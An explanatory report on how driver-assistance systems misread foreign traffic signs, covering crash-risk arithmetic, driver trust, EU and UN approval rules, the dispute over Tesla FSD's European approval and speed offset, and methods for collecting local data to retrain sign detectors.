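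When a system that only warns the driver reads a speed limit too high, the error is hard to notice because the car stays silent. A driver who relies on the warning may take the silence to mean that they are driving legally. If the system controls the car's speed, the driver also has less time to respond, because the car may change speed before they notice the error.

Automatic systems also differ in how strongly they act. The *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes some that make the accelerator pedal harder to press and others that limit the car's power. IIHS's *ISA best practices* (2026) adds that power-limiting systems don't brake. Adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, can brake. If both misread a motorway limit as 40 km/h, the car with limited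 power gradually loses speed, while the car on adaptive cruise control may slow sharply.

### A limit read too high

In an illustrative case, a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver takes one second to react, and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 30 km/h, a car travels 8.3 metres in the second before the driver brakes and another 5 metres while braking, so it stops after about 13 metres. At 44 km/h, the average top speed on the Brussels streets where the Tesla sped, the car travels 12.2 metres before the driver brakes. That leaves about a metre for braking, so the car is still going about 42 km/h when it reaches the point where the slower car stopped. At 50 km/h, it passes that point before the driver has begun to brake.

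The difference in speed matters most when the pedestrian steps out at a medium distance. The table shows how fast the car is still going when it reaches them.

| Distance to the pedestrian | From 30 km/h | From 44 km/h | From 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 24 km/h | 44 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 13.3 m | stops in time | 42 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 20 m | stops in time | 23 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 25 m | stops in time | stops in time | 22 km/h |
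| 28 m | stops in time | stops in time | stops in time |

Estimates of a pedestrian's risk of death at these impact speeds vary widely. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019) combined 20 studies and put the risk at 5% at 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h. Interpolating between these figures gives about 16% at 42 km/h and 29% at 50 km/h. The analysis also found signs of publication bias, so the published studies may not represent all the results researchers obtained.

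Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated lower risks from 202 recent American crashes. Police are less likely to record a collision that hurts nobody badly, so crash databases contain too many severe cases. The researchers gave those cases less weight to correct for this. They put the risk of death at 10% at 50 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h, which implies 3% to 4% at 42 km/h. They left out children under 16.

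In the example, a pedestrian 13 metres away is unhurt if the car is doing 30 km/h. Their risk of death is between 3% and 16% if it is doing 44 km/h, and between 10% and 29% at 50 km/h. Serious injury is much more likely than death. In Monfort and Mueller's data, the risk of a serious or worse injury reached 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h.

The same misread speed limit is more dangerous in a tall pickup than in a small car. In the American data, the front edge of the bonnet was 33 centimetres higher on the median pickup than on the median passenger car. In a collision at 56 km/h, that extra height raised the risk of serious or fatal injury from 52% to 91%. Monfort and Mueller also cite German crash data, mostly from passenger cars, in which the risk of death reached 10% only at 56 km/h. Their own estimate for American passenger cars was close to the German one.

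### A limit read too low

*‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, quotes a driver who said a Cupra he had rented abroad suddenly braked from 110 km/h to 40 km/h on a motorway. He thought it had picked up a limit from a side road. Another driver travelled 40 miles on the M1 motorway in an MG 5 that still showed a 40 mph limit from roadworks he had already passed. A Kia owner reported a reading that was too high, 80 mph near a school. None of the three mentions a crash.

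In the Cupra driver's case, the danger is being hit from behind. Suppose the car brakes at 3 m/s², less than half as hard as in the pedestrian example, and another car is following 30 metres back at the same speed. An attentive driver who reacts in one second has lost only 1.5 metres of the gap by then. A driver who is looking elsewhere hits the braking car after about four and a half seconds, while travelling 48 km/h faster than it. Harder braking or a shorter gap would leave even an attentive driver little room.

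Cars also make such errors in their own market. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports on British road tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for insurers. All three displayed limits that don't legally exist in the United Kingdom, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warns that such readings can cause harsh braking or acceleration when the car's cruise control follows them.

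Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, wants manufacturers to filter out readings that are not recognised limits in the country where the car is being driven. Such a filter needs only a list of legal limits, so it would be easy to extend to a new country. It would reject a reading of 100 mph in Britain but would not have corrected the MG driver's display, because 40 mph is a normal British limit.

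### Missed stop and no-entry signs

Most speed-assistance systems do not respond to stop signs, so missing one has no effect. The error matters in systems that drive through junctions, such as the one tested in Brussels. A car that drives past a stop sign may be in the path of crossing traffic a second later, whereas exceeding a limit by a few kilometres an hour makes a collision somewhat more likely and more severe.

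Missing a no-entry sign at a motorway exit can be worse still, because the car may drive into oncoming traffic. Two cars approaching each other at 100 km/h each close the distance at 56 metres a second, so drivers who first see each other at 200 metres have 3.6 seconds to avoid a collision. Average accuracy doesn't reflect this danger, because a misread no-entry sign and a misread parking sign each count as one error. A manufacturer entering a new country needs separate results for the few signs where a single mistake can be fatal.

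### Will the driver catch the error?

To correct the car, the driver has to notice the error and know what the sign requires. Drivers are less likely to notice an error if they trust the display too much. If they trust it too little, they ignore it or switch the function off, and lose the correct warnings too.

Thatcham's main concern is that drivers will trust these systems too little. The worst of the three cars it tested was right at only 74.3% of the places where the speed limit changed, although it showed the right limit for 91.3% of the distance. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* identifies this car as an MG ZS. A Tesla Model Y was right at 82.6% of the changes, according to Auto Express, and a BMW i5 at 90.3%. Thatcham considers even the BMW's result too poor for most drivers to accept. But its tests measured only the cars, so its view of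 drivers' trust is the judgement of experienced engineers, not a test result.

In a survey for Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars?*, 46% of drivers said they turned speed assistance off at least some of the time. Al-Ani told Auto Express that errors of the kind he measured are the reason, but according to Which?, most people who had disabled it felt they didn't need it. Lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back into its lane, drew more complaints, with half of those who turned it off finding it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

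The two explanations may overlap, since a driver who has seen several wrong limits could well decide they don't need the function. Still, the survey suggests that better sign recognition would persuade only some drivers to leave it on. University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* lists false alarms and constant beeping among the reasons drivers reject assistance systems in general, and says that some give up on a system after one bad experience. If that is typical, a few wrong warnings on the first day in a rental car could matter more than the average error rate.

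Lorry drivers seem more tolerant of speed assistance than of lane-keeping assistance. Of more than 500 lorry drivers surveyed, 16% switched off speed assistance and 56% switched off lane-keeping assistance, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026).

Switching the function off usually does more harm than good, even in the MG, the weakest car in Thatcham's test. Over four changes of speed limit, the MG would display about three correct limits and one wrong one, so a driver who switched the function off would lose three correct readings to avoid one error. Switching it off seems more worthwhile to drivers than it is because they notice false alarms more than correct readings.

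### What visitors understand

Drivers' knowledge of signs is a stronger safeguard at home than abroad. Jamson and Mrozek (2016), in *Is three the magic number?*, asked 127 drivers living in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom to write down the meaning of 31 European signs chosen for their importance to safety. The drivers explained 59% correctly, 12% partly and 29% wrongly. British residents did worst, with 50% correct and 35% wrong.

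Nearly everyone understood the clearest sign, but only 4% fully understood the hardest. Of the 31 signs, nine are used in all three countries and 13 in none. The drivers therefore knew some of the signs from home, and would probably have done worse on foreign signs alone. Jamson and Mrozek recruited the drivers through social media, which may have attracted people with an interest in driving. People who often drove abroad did no better than the rest, so experience of foreign roads may not protect drivers much.

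*Traffic sign symbol comprehension*, a 2003 study of drivers in Canada, Finland, Israel and Poland, also found that about 60% of answers were correct. *Traffic control device comprehension* surveyed drivers at two Florida airports and found that more international than domestic drivers misunderstood American signs, road markings and signals.

Drivers sometimes take an unfamiliar sign to mean the opposite of what it does. In *An Eye-tracking Evaluation of Driver Distraction and Unfamiliar Road Signs*, Hurtado and Chiasson had 50 people recruited in Canada drive past Canadian, German and Chinese signs in a simulator and say aloud what each one meant. Half drove on a highway and half in a city. 20 of the 25 highway drivers and 24 of the 25 city drivers gave at least one German sign the opposite of its real meaning.

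The German no-overtaking sign and the sign that ends the ban caused particular trouble. A diagonal line through a symbol usually means a ban in Canada, but in Germany the red ring marks the ban and the diagonal line marks its end. A Canadian may therefore mistake the end of a ban for its start, which is harmless, or mistake the ban for permission to overtake, which can lead to a head-on collision.

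Drivers who make such mistakes may not realize they need help. Jamson and Mrozek cite an earlier experiment in which people who gave a sign its opposite meaning answered faster than people who made slight errors. The experimenters called the faster group "wrong but sure". A closed-set classifier similarly gives wrong answers with high confidence, but for a different reason.

Other drivers in the simulator noticed that they didn't understand a sign, and some stopped in the road to work out what it meant. On the highway, drivers looked at each Chinese sign for an average of 4.1 seconds, each Canadian sign for 3.7 seconds and each German sign for 3.4 seconds, so drivers don't always look longer at unfamiliar signs. A car at 100 km/h travels 114 metres in 4.1 seconds, although the drivers didn't look at the sign continuously for that long. Hurtado and Chiasson had asked them to identify every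 sign, which few people do on a real road.

These findings weaken the usual case for relying on the driver. Suppose a car misreads 10% of the signs in a country and a visitor misunderstands 30%. Both would fail on 3% of the signs if their errors were unrelated, but on 10% if the visitor also misunderstood every sign the car misread. The true figure is probably in between, because an unusual local design can confuse both the visitor and the car.

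Speed limit signs are an exception, since almost any visitor can read a 50 in a red ring. But visitors may not know an unposted general limit, or a rule such as the ban on overtaking in Belgian cycle streets. Local drivers are more likely to know these rules, so an approval test with them would make the system look safer than it is when a visitor drives a rental car.

### Evidence of harm

The road tests and drivers' accounts document errors but not injuries, so they don't show how many misread signs lead to a crash. Hurtado and Chiasson cite research in which tourists on Crete were 2.5 times as vulnerable to accidents, and other work that found higher accident rates among foreign drivers turning at intersections. Unfamiliar signs may contribute to both, but so may unfamiliar roads and rental cars.

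To trace a crash to a misread sign, an investigator would need records of which limit the car displayed, whether a driver assistance function was acting on it and whether the driver relied on it. If a police report gives only excessive speed as the cause, the investigator can't tell whether the driver ignored a correct warning or the car showed 50 in a 30 zone.

### What speed assistance prevents

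The possible harm has to be weighed against the speeding these systems prevent. New York City equipped about 500 of its own vehicles with active ISA, which stops a vehicle from accelerating once it is 11 mph (18 km/h) above the limit. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 of these vehicles with 270 similar ones without the device, counting only the time when traffic was light enough for a driver to speed.

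Before the city switched the devices on, its vehicles spent 3.17% of this time more than 11 mph above the limit. Afterwards the share fell by 64%, to about 1.1%. It fell by about 50% on roads with a 25 mph limit and 82% on roads with a 50 mph limit. Drivers spent as much time as before at up to 11 mph over the limit, where the device didn't act. With the same tolerance in a 30 km/h zone, a car could reach nearly 48 km/h, so the device would not have stopped most of the speeding in Brussels.

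The New York devices took their limits from a satellite-based map rather than a camera, so the result shows what speed assistance can do when the limit is mostly right. A system that misreads foreign signs would achieve less. City employees also could not turn the device off, but could press a button to suspend it for 15 seconds, for example to join a highway. Private drivers who can switch their system off would probably benefit less.

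Results from London are similar. Yahoodik and colleagues report that buses with active ISA cut the share of time they spent speeding in 20 mph zones from 14.9% to 1.0% on one route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on another.

Less speeding should mean fewer deaths, but most figures for deaths are projections. The EU-funded PROSPER study projected that road deaths in six countries would fall by 19% to 28% if buyers were free to choose ISA, and by 26% to 50% if governments required it. A Dutch study estimated 21% fewer deaths and 15% fewer hospital admissions. There is less evidence from actual collisions. One of eight fleet managers interviewed for *ISA best practices* estimated that preventable collisions had fallen by 30%.

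As an illustration, suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year and speed assistance would prevent 19% of them, the lowest of the PROSPER projections. If wrong readings and drivers switching the system off together halved that benefit, it would still save 95 lives a year. Withholding the function because of its errors would make sense only if those errors caused more than 95 deaths a year.

A manufacturer could offer the display and warnings in a new country but leave automatic control off until it has tested the system there. But PROSPER expected active systems to save more lives than warnings alone. The manufacturer could also limit acceleration without braking, as in New York. That would prevent the sudden braking the Cupra driver described and keep much of the benefit, but it wouldn't help when the system reads a limit as too high.

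## What must a manufacturer show before selling the system in a new country?

To sell a car in the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, an authority's decision that a vehicle or system meets the rules and may be sold. The manufacturer can apply in any member country, and an approval under the normal EU rules is valid in all 27. One authority's tests therefore have to cover countries whose signs may differ from its own. The rules for speed assistance and supervised steering handle this differently.

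### Six signs and a 400-kilometre drive

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires intelligent speed assistance in new cars on the grounds that it has high potential to reduce casualties. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which has applied since July 2022, every system must tell the driver the speed limit and, when the car exceeds it, either warn the driver or hold the speed down.

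An annex lists each member country's speed limit signs and the limit the system should show for each. It includes signs that imply a limit without displaying one, such as the motorway sign, which for cars means 120 km/h in Belgium, 130 in Czechia and 140 in Bulgaria. Stop signs, no-entry signs and overtaking bans are not on the list, so a system can pass without recognising any of them.

The manufacturer is responsible for the whole list of signs, but the technical service, which carries out the tests for the authority, has to try only a few of them.

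| Part of the approval | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|
| Signs with a number | The right limit for at least three signs, within two seconds of passing each one |
| Signs without a number, or with a crossed-out number | The same for at least three more signs |
| Test drive | 400 km on public roads in the EU, with at least 25% each in towns, on country roads and on motorways or similar roads, and at least 15% in the dark |
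| Accuracy on the drive | The right limit for at least 90% of the distance, and for at least 80% on each type of road |
| All other signs and countries | Documents |
| Lifetime | The same accuracy for at least 14 years after the car's manufacture |

The technical service chooses the signs from those used in the country where it tests. Numbered signs must stand in places that the car's map doesn't list, so the car can't look up the limit. The drive may end after 300 km if the result has settled. The technical service can accept the manufacturer's own data for some parts.

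The test drive can take place within a single country. Its route must start and end at the same place, which makes a drive through several countries awkward. No drive is required in the other 26 EU countries. For these, the manufacturer submits documents that identify difficult situations, explain how the system copes with them and assess the reliability of its map. The technical service then judges whether the manufacturer has taken reasonable steps.

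### How much error the rule permits

A system may show the wrong limit for 40 of the 400 kilometres and still pass. If 100 of the 400 kilometres are in towns, it may show the wrong limit for up to 20 of those.

Measuring accuracy by distance gives most weight to long stretches with a single speed limit. The MG ZS in Thatcham's British tests did well enough by distance to meet the overall EU threshold, although it got about a quarter of the speed limit changes wrong. A car that got every 30 km/h zone wrong would still score 85% in towns and 96% overall if those zones made up 15 of the 100 urban kilometres and it made no other errors.

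The result therefore depends on the route, which the manufacturer, the technical service and the authority agree on in advance. The regulation prohibits extreme routes, so a manufacturer could object to one made up mostly of unusual streets.

The technical service also excludes from the calculation signs that are missing, partly hidden or ambiguous, and signs with extra information about times, weather or vehicle types. It does the same with signs that a country introduced, or whose meaning it changed, in the previous 12 months. These exclusions are fair to manufacturers, since a person might misunderstand the same signs. But they leave out school-zone hours and panels in the local language, which are among the harder things for a foreign system to read.

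A manufacturer can ask the technical service to count excluded stretches that its system got right. Suppose the technical service excludes 60 of the 400 kilometres, and the system is right on 304 of the remaining 340. The score is 89.4%, and the car fails. If the system was also right on 40 of the excluded kilometres and the technical service agrees to count them, the score becomes 344 out of 380, or 90.5%, and the car passes.

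When a sign is hidden, missing or ambiguous and the system has no limit to show, it must make this clear to the driver. If it displays an assumed limit, it has to add a question mark. This would help with a sign that the software flags as unreadable, but not with one that a closed-set classifier misreads with high confidence.

### Borders, regions and new signs

A system that needs to know which country it is in may detect the country automatically or let the driver choose it from a menu. The driver's choice stays stored after the engine is switched off. A car that complies with the rule could therefore use the wrong motorway limit if a visitor drives from Belgium to Czechia and forgets to change the setting.

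The rules are more lenient about regional differences, since a manufacturer may use the most common general limit for the whole country. The Belgian list gives 50 km/h for the sign at the entrance to a town, with 30 as an option only for systems that can tell which region they are in. A speed-assistance system that shows 50 after a town sign in Brussels therefore counts as correct, although the region's general limit is 30. If FSD makes the same assumption, that could explain many of the wrong limits in the Belgian test. The list still requires 30 in signposted 30 zones.

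The 14-year requirement means the system in a car built in December 2026 must stay accurate until December 2040. Manufacturers must supply updates when the list of signs changes, and at least once a year for systems that use maps. Updates are free for the first seven years. After that, the manufacturer may charge a reasonable fee, so an owner who doesn't pay could be left with an old map.

When authorities later check cars of an approved type, they also don't count signs without numbers that a country has added to the list since the approval, unless the manufacturer asks them to. The manufacturer has to provide an update for such a sign, but these checks won't show whether the car can read it.

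### Supervised steering and national traffic rules

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed for long periods while the driver supervises. It came into force on 22 September 2024 under a 1958 agreement that provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals (United Nations, 2024).

The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a movement that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. When the system starts a manoeuvre, it must be designed to follow national traffic rules. When the driver starts one, the system only assists and doesn't have to ensure the manoeuvre is legal. The driver remains responsible in both cases.

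If the software began the attempts to overtake cyclists in Belgian cycle streets, it should have been designed to obey Belgium's ban on doing so. This principle doesn't cover driving at 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone without leaving the lane, because that is not a manoeuvre.

The regulation's wording also affects what an authority checks. It uses "shall" for requirements that a system must always meet, "shall aim to" for those that circumstances may prevent it from meeting, and "shall be designed to" where an authority can judge the design more easily than the performance. The requirement to obey national traffic rules uses "shall be designed to", so an authority may rely on the manufacturer's description of how the software chooses its actions, without testing every local rule on the road.

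The regulation's introduction states that full compliance with traffic rules may be impossible because they are complex and vary between countries. It assumes that the driver's continued involvement will compensate for this. That assumption is weakest for visitors, who may not know the rule the car is breaking.

Approval is based on three kinds of evidence: an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer's monitoring of cars in use. Monitoring could reveal errors that the tests missed, but it works better for crashes, which leave a clear record when an airbag goes off, than for misread signs. If a car drives through a 30 km/h zone at 44 km/h, there may be no record of the error unless someone compares the car's speed with the legal limit.

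Manufacturers have cited recognition errors as a reason to let drivers exceed the limit the car displays. At a UN meeting in September 2023, their international association, OICA, wanted to leave the choice of speed to the driver. Its reasons, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, included misdetected signs, ambiguous situations and the flow of traffic. The argument is sound when a car reads a motorway limit as 40, because the driver needs a quick way to override the error. It is less convincing for a setting that exceeds every limit by a fixed percentage, because it also applies when the car reads the sign correctly.

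### How FSD entered Europe

FSD does more than existing rules allow, so Tesla needed an exemption. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* explains that Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation allows exemptions for new technologies that don't meet current requirements. A country can approve the technology for its own roads, and other countries can then accept that approval or wait for an EU decision.

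The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW reports testing the system for more than 18 months on its own track and on public roads. It calls the system at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly.

By 12 June, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that an Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was still a concern but that the driver's responsibility had settled the matter. According to InsideEVs, Greece's transport ministry accused Tesla of using "data from the other side of the Atlantic" but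 still expected a very significant drop in accidents.

Supporters also point to driving in Europe. Slovenia's infrastructure minister called the system safe and efficient and noted that it doesn't get tired or fall asleep, according to DonanımHaber's *Tesla'dan etkileyici manevra*. The same article reports that Tesla test-drove more than 460,000 km in Spain over two years. The Dutch authorities said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the software "without any relevant incidents", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

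Although 24 million kilometres is a lot of driving, it averages only about 600 km per car and can't show much about the most serious crashes. If ordinary traffic causes five deaths per billion kilometres, we would expect an average of 0.12 deaths over that distance. A system several times as dangerous could easily have covered it without a death. It is also unclear whether "relevant incidents" included misread speed limits.

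The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, disputes the claimed benefit. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that Tesla's system must be shown to prevent crashes that compulsory safety technology doesn't already prevent, and to create no new risks. ETSC finds no public evidence for either. In April, its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) added that the system seemed to go beyond what even the next planned changes to Regulation No. 171 would allow. Proposals from that month, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but only on motorway-like roads.

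### The dispute over the speed offset

The strongest opposition concerned Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts the car's speed to the surrounding traffic. Sweden's Transport Administration wants Tesla to remove the car's ability to exceed speed limits, but the separate Transport Agency, which votes for Sweden, was still deciding in June, according to Just Auto. On 29 September, ETSC (2026) called on the EU to reject both functions and argued that the offset breaches UN and EU rules. Tesla counters that the driver remains in control and can take over at any time.

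Tesla has since reached a compromise with Germany. Drivers could previously set an offset of up to 50% above the speed limit, and TechCentral.ie reports that the maximum is now 10%. In a 30 km/h zone, the highest setting falls from 45 km/h to 33 km/h. The offset function still exists, so the cap doesn't fully meet the Swedish demand.

The cap also doesn't prevent speeding caused by wrong readings, because the software calculates the percentage from the limit it has identified, even if that limit is wrong. If it shows 50 in a 30 zone, a 10% offset allows 55. The Belgian testers had set the offset to zero and the car still sped, so the compromise would probably not have changed their results. Regulators have mainly debated whether a driver may choose to exceed a limit, which is a separate problem from the incorrect limits found in the Belgian test.

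### The vote that moved to December

The Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, where member countries meet the European Commission, makes the decision. Tesla had said that the committee might vote on 6 October 2026, but the draft agenda set aside only 25 minutes to continue the discussion, and the committee did not vote. ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports that the next meeting was moved from 1 December to 15 December.

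Approval became more likely in the meantime, as the EU's two largest countries moved to support it. Germany's transport minister supported quick approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). On 4 December, France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote in favour. He had refused the system in July (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*). The system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, fits the warning in Regulation No. 171 that misleading terms can make drivers rely too much on a system.

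As of 5 December, the vote had not yet taken place. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 EU countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In September, the seven countries that had approved or recognised FSD had about 12% of the population. By late November, about a dozen countries, including Italy, had followed the Netherlands in approving or recognising it. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the population, which would bring the original seven countries' share to roughly 59%. If all ten vote in favour, adding either Spain or Poland would bring the share above 65%, but the proposal would still need the support of 15 countries.

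A rejection would affect countries where people already use the system. The Danish road authority expects the Dutch approval to lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it to end too, according to TechCentral.ie. An approval would affect manufacturers other than Tesla, because the Commission would then have to propose matching changes to Regulation No. 171, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. ETSC objects that a committee meeting in private would in effect set policy for all manufacturers, with no formal way for outsiders to comment.

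### Selling first and investigating later

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and no authority approves driver-assistance software before its release. A European or Asian manufacturer could therefore sell a system there without showing any official that it reads American speed limit signs. The pressure to make the system read them correctly comes from customers, lawsuits and the risk of an investigation.

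New functions reach American drivers sooner as a result. In Europe, an authority tests each update to Tesla's system before release and can refuse it, according to TechCentral.ie. This review can stop a bad update, but it can also delay one that corrects how the system reads a sign.

American authorities are stronger than European ones once a system is in use. ETSC's letter to ministers mentions two federal investigations of the American version of FSD, one into cars running red lights. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe has no counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent American agency that investigates crashes. If a misread foreign sign contributed to a crash in Europe, no such agency would check for the same error in other countries.

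Consumer test programmes also put pressure on manufacturers, because a poor rating can reduce a car's sales even though it doesn't keep the car off the market. Euro NCAP in Europe and ANCAP in Australia and New Zealand include speed assistance in their star ratings for new cars, and IIHS has drafted its own rating. These programmes could make up for a weakness in the EU test by publishing how often a car correctly identifies a change in the speed limit, as Thatcham did. They would need to test in several countries, though, because a rating earned on one country's roads is a poor guide to how well the car handles another's signs.

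### One approval for many countries

The main argument for mutual recognition is that it saves time. If each of 27 authorities repeated an 18-month test, small countries might wait years for a technology that prevents crashes, and manufacturers might not bother selling there. Most of what an authority examines, such as braking, steering and how the car monitors its driver, also works the same way across borders.

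Tests in one country don't show whether a car follows another country's signs and traffic rules. For example, a drive on Dutch roads can't show whether it obeys a Belgian overtaking ban. The manufacturer also chooses where to apply for approval, so the authority with the most unusual signs may never test the car. The collision rates that Tesla published for the EU request don't measure how well the car follows a particular country's rules.

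A country could accept the common tests and still add a short one of its own, as Belgium did with its 5,000 km of local driving. If all 27 EU members did the same, the total would be 135,000 km, less than a third of the distance Tesla reportedly drove in Spain.

The signs and rules a test covers, however, matter more than its distance. A campaign group found the Belgian errors in about 400 km because it went looking for 30 zones, residential zones and cycle streets. A national test would be more useful if each country listed the signs and rules that a foreign system is most likely to get wrong, and required the car to pass each of them several times. The EU's sign list already covers speed limits, but there is no equivalent for overtaking bans, priority rules or no-entry signs, which matter more once the car steers itself.

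## How is local driving data collected, and how much is enough?

A manufacturer whose system misreads a country's signs usually needs images from that country's roads. It can send its own test cars, use recordings from customers' cars already in the country, or obtain footage from another company. Somebody who knows the local signs then has to label the images.

### From a test drive to an updated system

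A local data campaign with test cars has five steps:

1. The team plans a route, usually with fixed shares of city streets, country roads and motorways.
2. A car with the production camera drives the route and saves images with their satellite positions.
3. People or software draw a rectangle around each sign and give it a class.
4. Engineers fine-tune the existing model on most of the labelled images.
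5. They test the new model on images from roads it has not trained on, and then in a car.

The recording equipment can be simple. For *Transfer Learning-based Road Damage Detection for Multiple Countries* (2020), researchers fixed a smartphone to the windscreen and drove through parts of India, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The phone took one picture a second, or one every 11 metres at 40 km/h, so the pictures barely overlapped. The researchers were looking for cracks in the road just ahead, but a distant sign would cover only a few pixels in their 600-by-600-pixel images. A manufacturer also has reason to use its own camera, because images from a phone would differ from its existing ones in camera as well as country.

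Labelling takes more human work, although software can do much of it. *SignEye* (2024) describes a collection of more than 20,000 images of Chinese roads. The researchers labelled a small part by hand and trained a model on it to label more images. People corrected some of these labels, the researchers retrained the model, and the cycle repeated until every sign had a description. The software produced 85% of the more than 50,000 descriptions without help, which left about 7,500 that needed a person.

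A model that labels its own training images may mislabel an unfamiliar sign and then learn from the mistake. People should therefore check new sign designs first, and they need to know what the designs mean. *Crowd Sourcing based Active Learning Approach for Parking Sign Recognition* (2018) paid online workers to find parking signs in Google's street images of San Francisco, and taught them using the city's own dictionary of parking signs. A labeller outside Belgium would need similar help with a Belgian cycle street sign.

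At an average of 50 km/h, one car needs 2,000 hours to cover 100,000 km, or 250 eight-hour working days. The cost is harder to estimate because few prices for test drives are published.

### Customers' cars and other companies' footage

Tesla trains FSD on video clips from its customers' cars and has drawn on billions of miles of driving, according to Electrek. Customers drive on streets that no test team would plan to visit, and their cars have the same cameras that the system uses. But a manufacturer can't collect data this way until it has sold cars in the country, so its first customers there drive with a system that has not been trained on local roads. It also needs legal permission to use the recordings and to send them abroad if its computers are in another country.

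Customers' driving isn't always a good example for a model to learn from. If they drive at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, a model trained on their driving may learn to do the same.

Other companies offer driving data that has already been recorded. NVIDIA advertises a dataset with 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities, cut into 310,895 clips of 20 seconds. That averages 69 hours per country but only about 40 minutes per city, so many local signs will appear rarely or never.

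| Step | Own test cars | Customers' cars | Another company's footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Planned route with the production camera | Everyday trips, once cars are on sale there | Already done, usually with a different camera |
| Labelling | Most images that show a sign | A small selection, because there is too much video | Supplied labels may need converting to the manufacturer's classes |
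| Fine-tuning | Directly on the labelled images | The same, if the law allows it | May need a correction for the camera |
| Validation | Roads left out of training | New trips, checked against known signs | Still needs a drive in the manufacturer's own car |
| Main expense | Drivers and cars | Uploading, storing and choosing clips | Licence and conversion |

### Choosing places before the drive

All three routes produce far more images of common signs than of unfamiliar ones. An existing detector can help by picking out images that contain signs, but it misses some of the signs that were not in its training data, so the images a manufacturer needs most are the most likely to be left out. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) used a detector for part of its selection and also spread its selection across towns and countryside.

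Wu and colleagues propose searching public street-view images of the target country for unfamiliar signs, then sending the test car only to those places. They tested the idea on Poland, Sweden and France, using a detector trained on German images. The driving images came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which records where each image was taken. For each position, the team looked for Mapillary street-view images within ten metres and kept up to ten. They found at least one for more than 80% of the positions.

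One of their two selection methods compares signs. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, a language model that accepts images, lists the signs in each street-view image and fills in the eight properties that Wu and colleagues use to describe a sign. The software then finds the German sign with the fewest differing properties and counts the differences:

score of a place = sum, over its different signs, of the differences from the closest German sign

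A place in Poland with three signs might score as follows.

| Sign in Poland | Closest sign in the German data | Properties that differ | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 50 | Speed limit 50 | None | 0 |
| Yellow triangle warning of pedestrians | White triangle warning of pedestrians | Background colour | 1 |
| Green direction sign to Warszawa | Blue direction sign to Berlin | Background colour, text, language | 3 |
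| Total | | | 4 |

The software ranks all places by this score and selects from the top. A place without a street-view image gets zero.

The other method compares whole images. It uses CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers and measures the distance to the tenth-closest German image. This method is less suited to signs because an image can look unusual for many other reasons, and one of its top choices showed no road scene.

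### A quarter of the Polish data

Without fine-tuning, the detector scored an AP of 0.552 on German images, 0.494 on Polish and Swedish ones and 0.447 on French ones. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on different shares of the Polish training images.

| Share of the Polish images | Random choice | Chosen by comparing images | Chosen by comparing signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.540 | 0.558 | 0.570 |
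| 10% | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.594 |
| 15% | 0.585 | 0.570 | 0.618 |
| 20% | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.624 |
| 25% | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.639 |
| 50% | 0.638 | 0.619 | 0.647 |
| 75% | 0.615 | 0.666 | 0.667 |
| 100% | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 |

A quarter of the images, chosen by comparing the signs in them, did as well as a random half and practically as well as the whole set. Choosing by comparing whole images was barely better than choosing at random. Wu and colleagues report an average advantage of 0.03 for it, but the figures in the table give about 0.003.

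Comparing signs also worked best in Sweden and France with a quarter of each country's data. For these two countries, the figures in the last column are the scores for random choice plus the gains that Wu and colleagues report.

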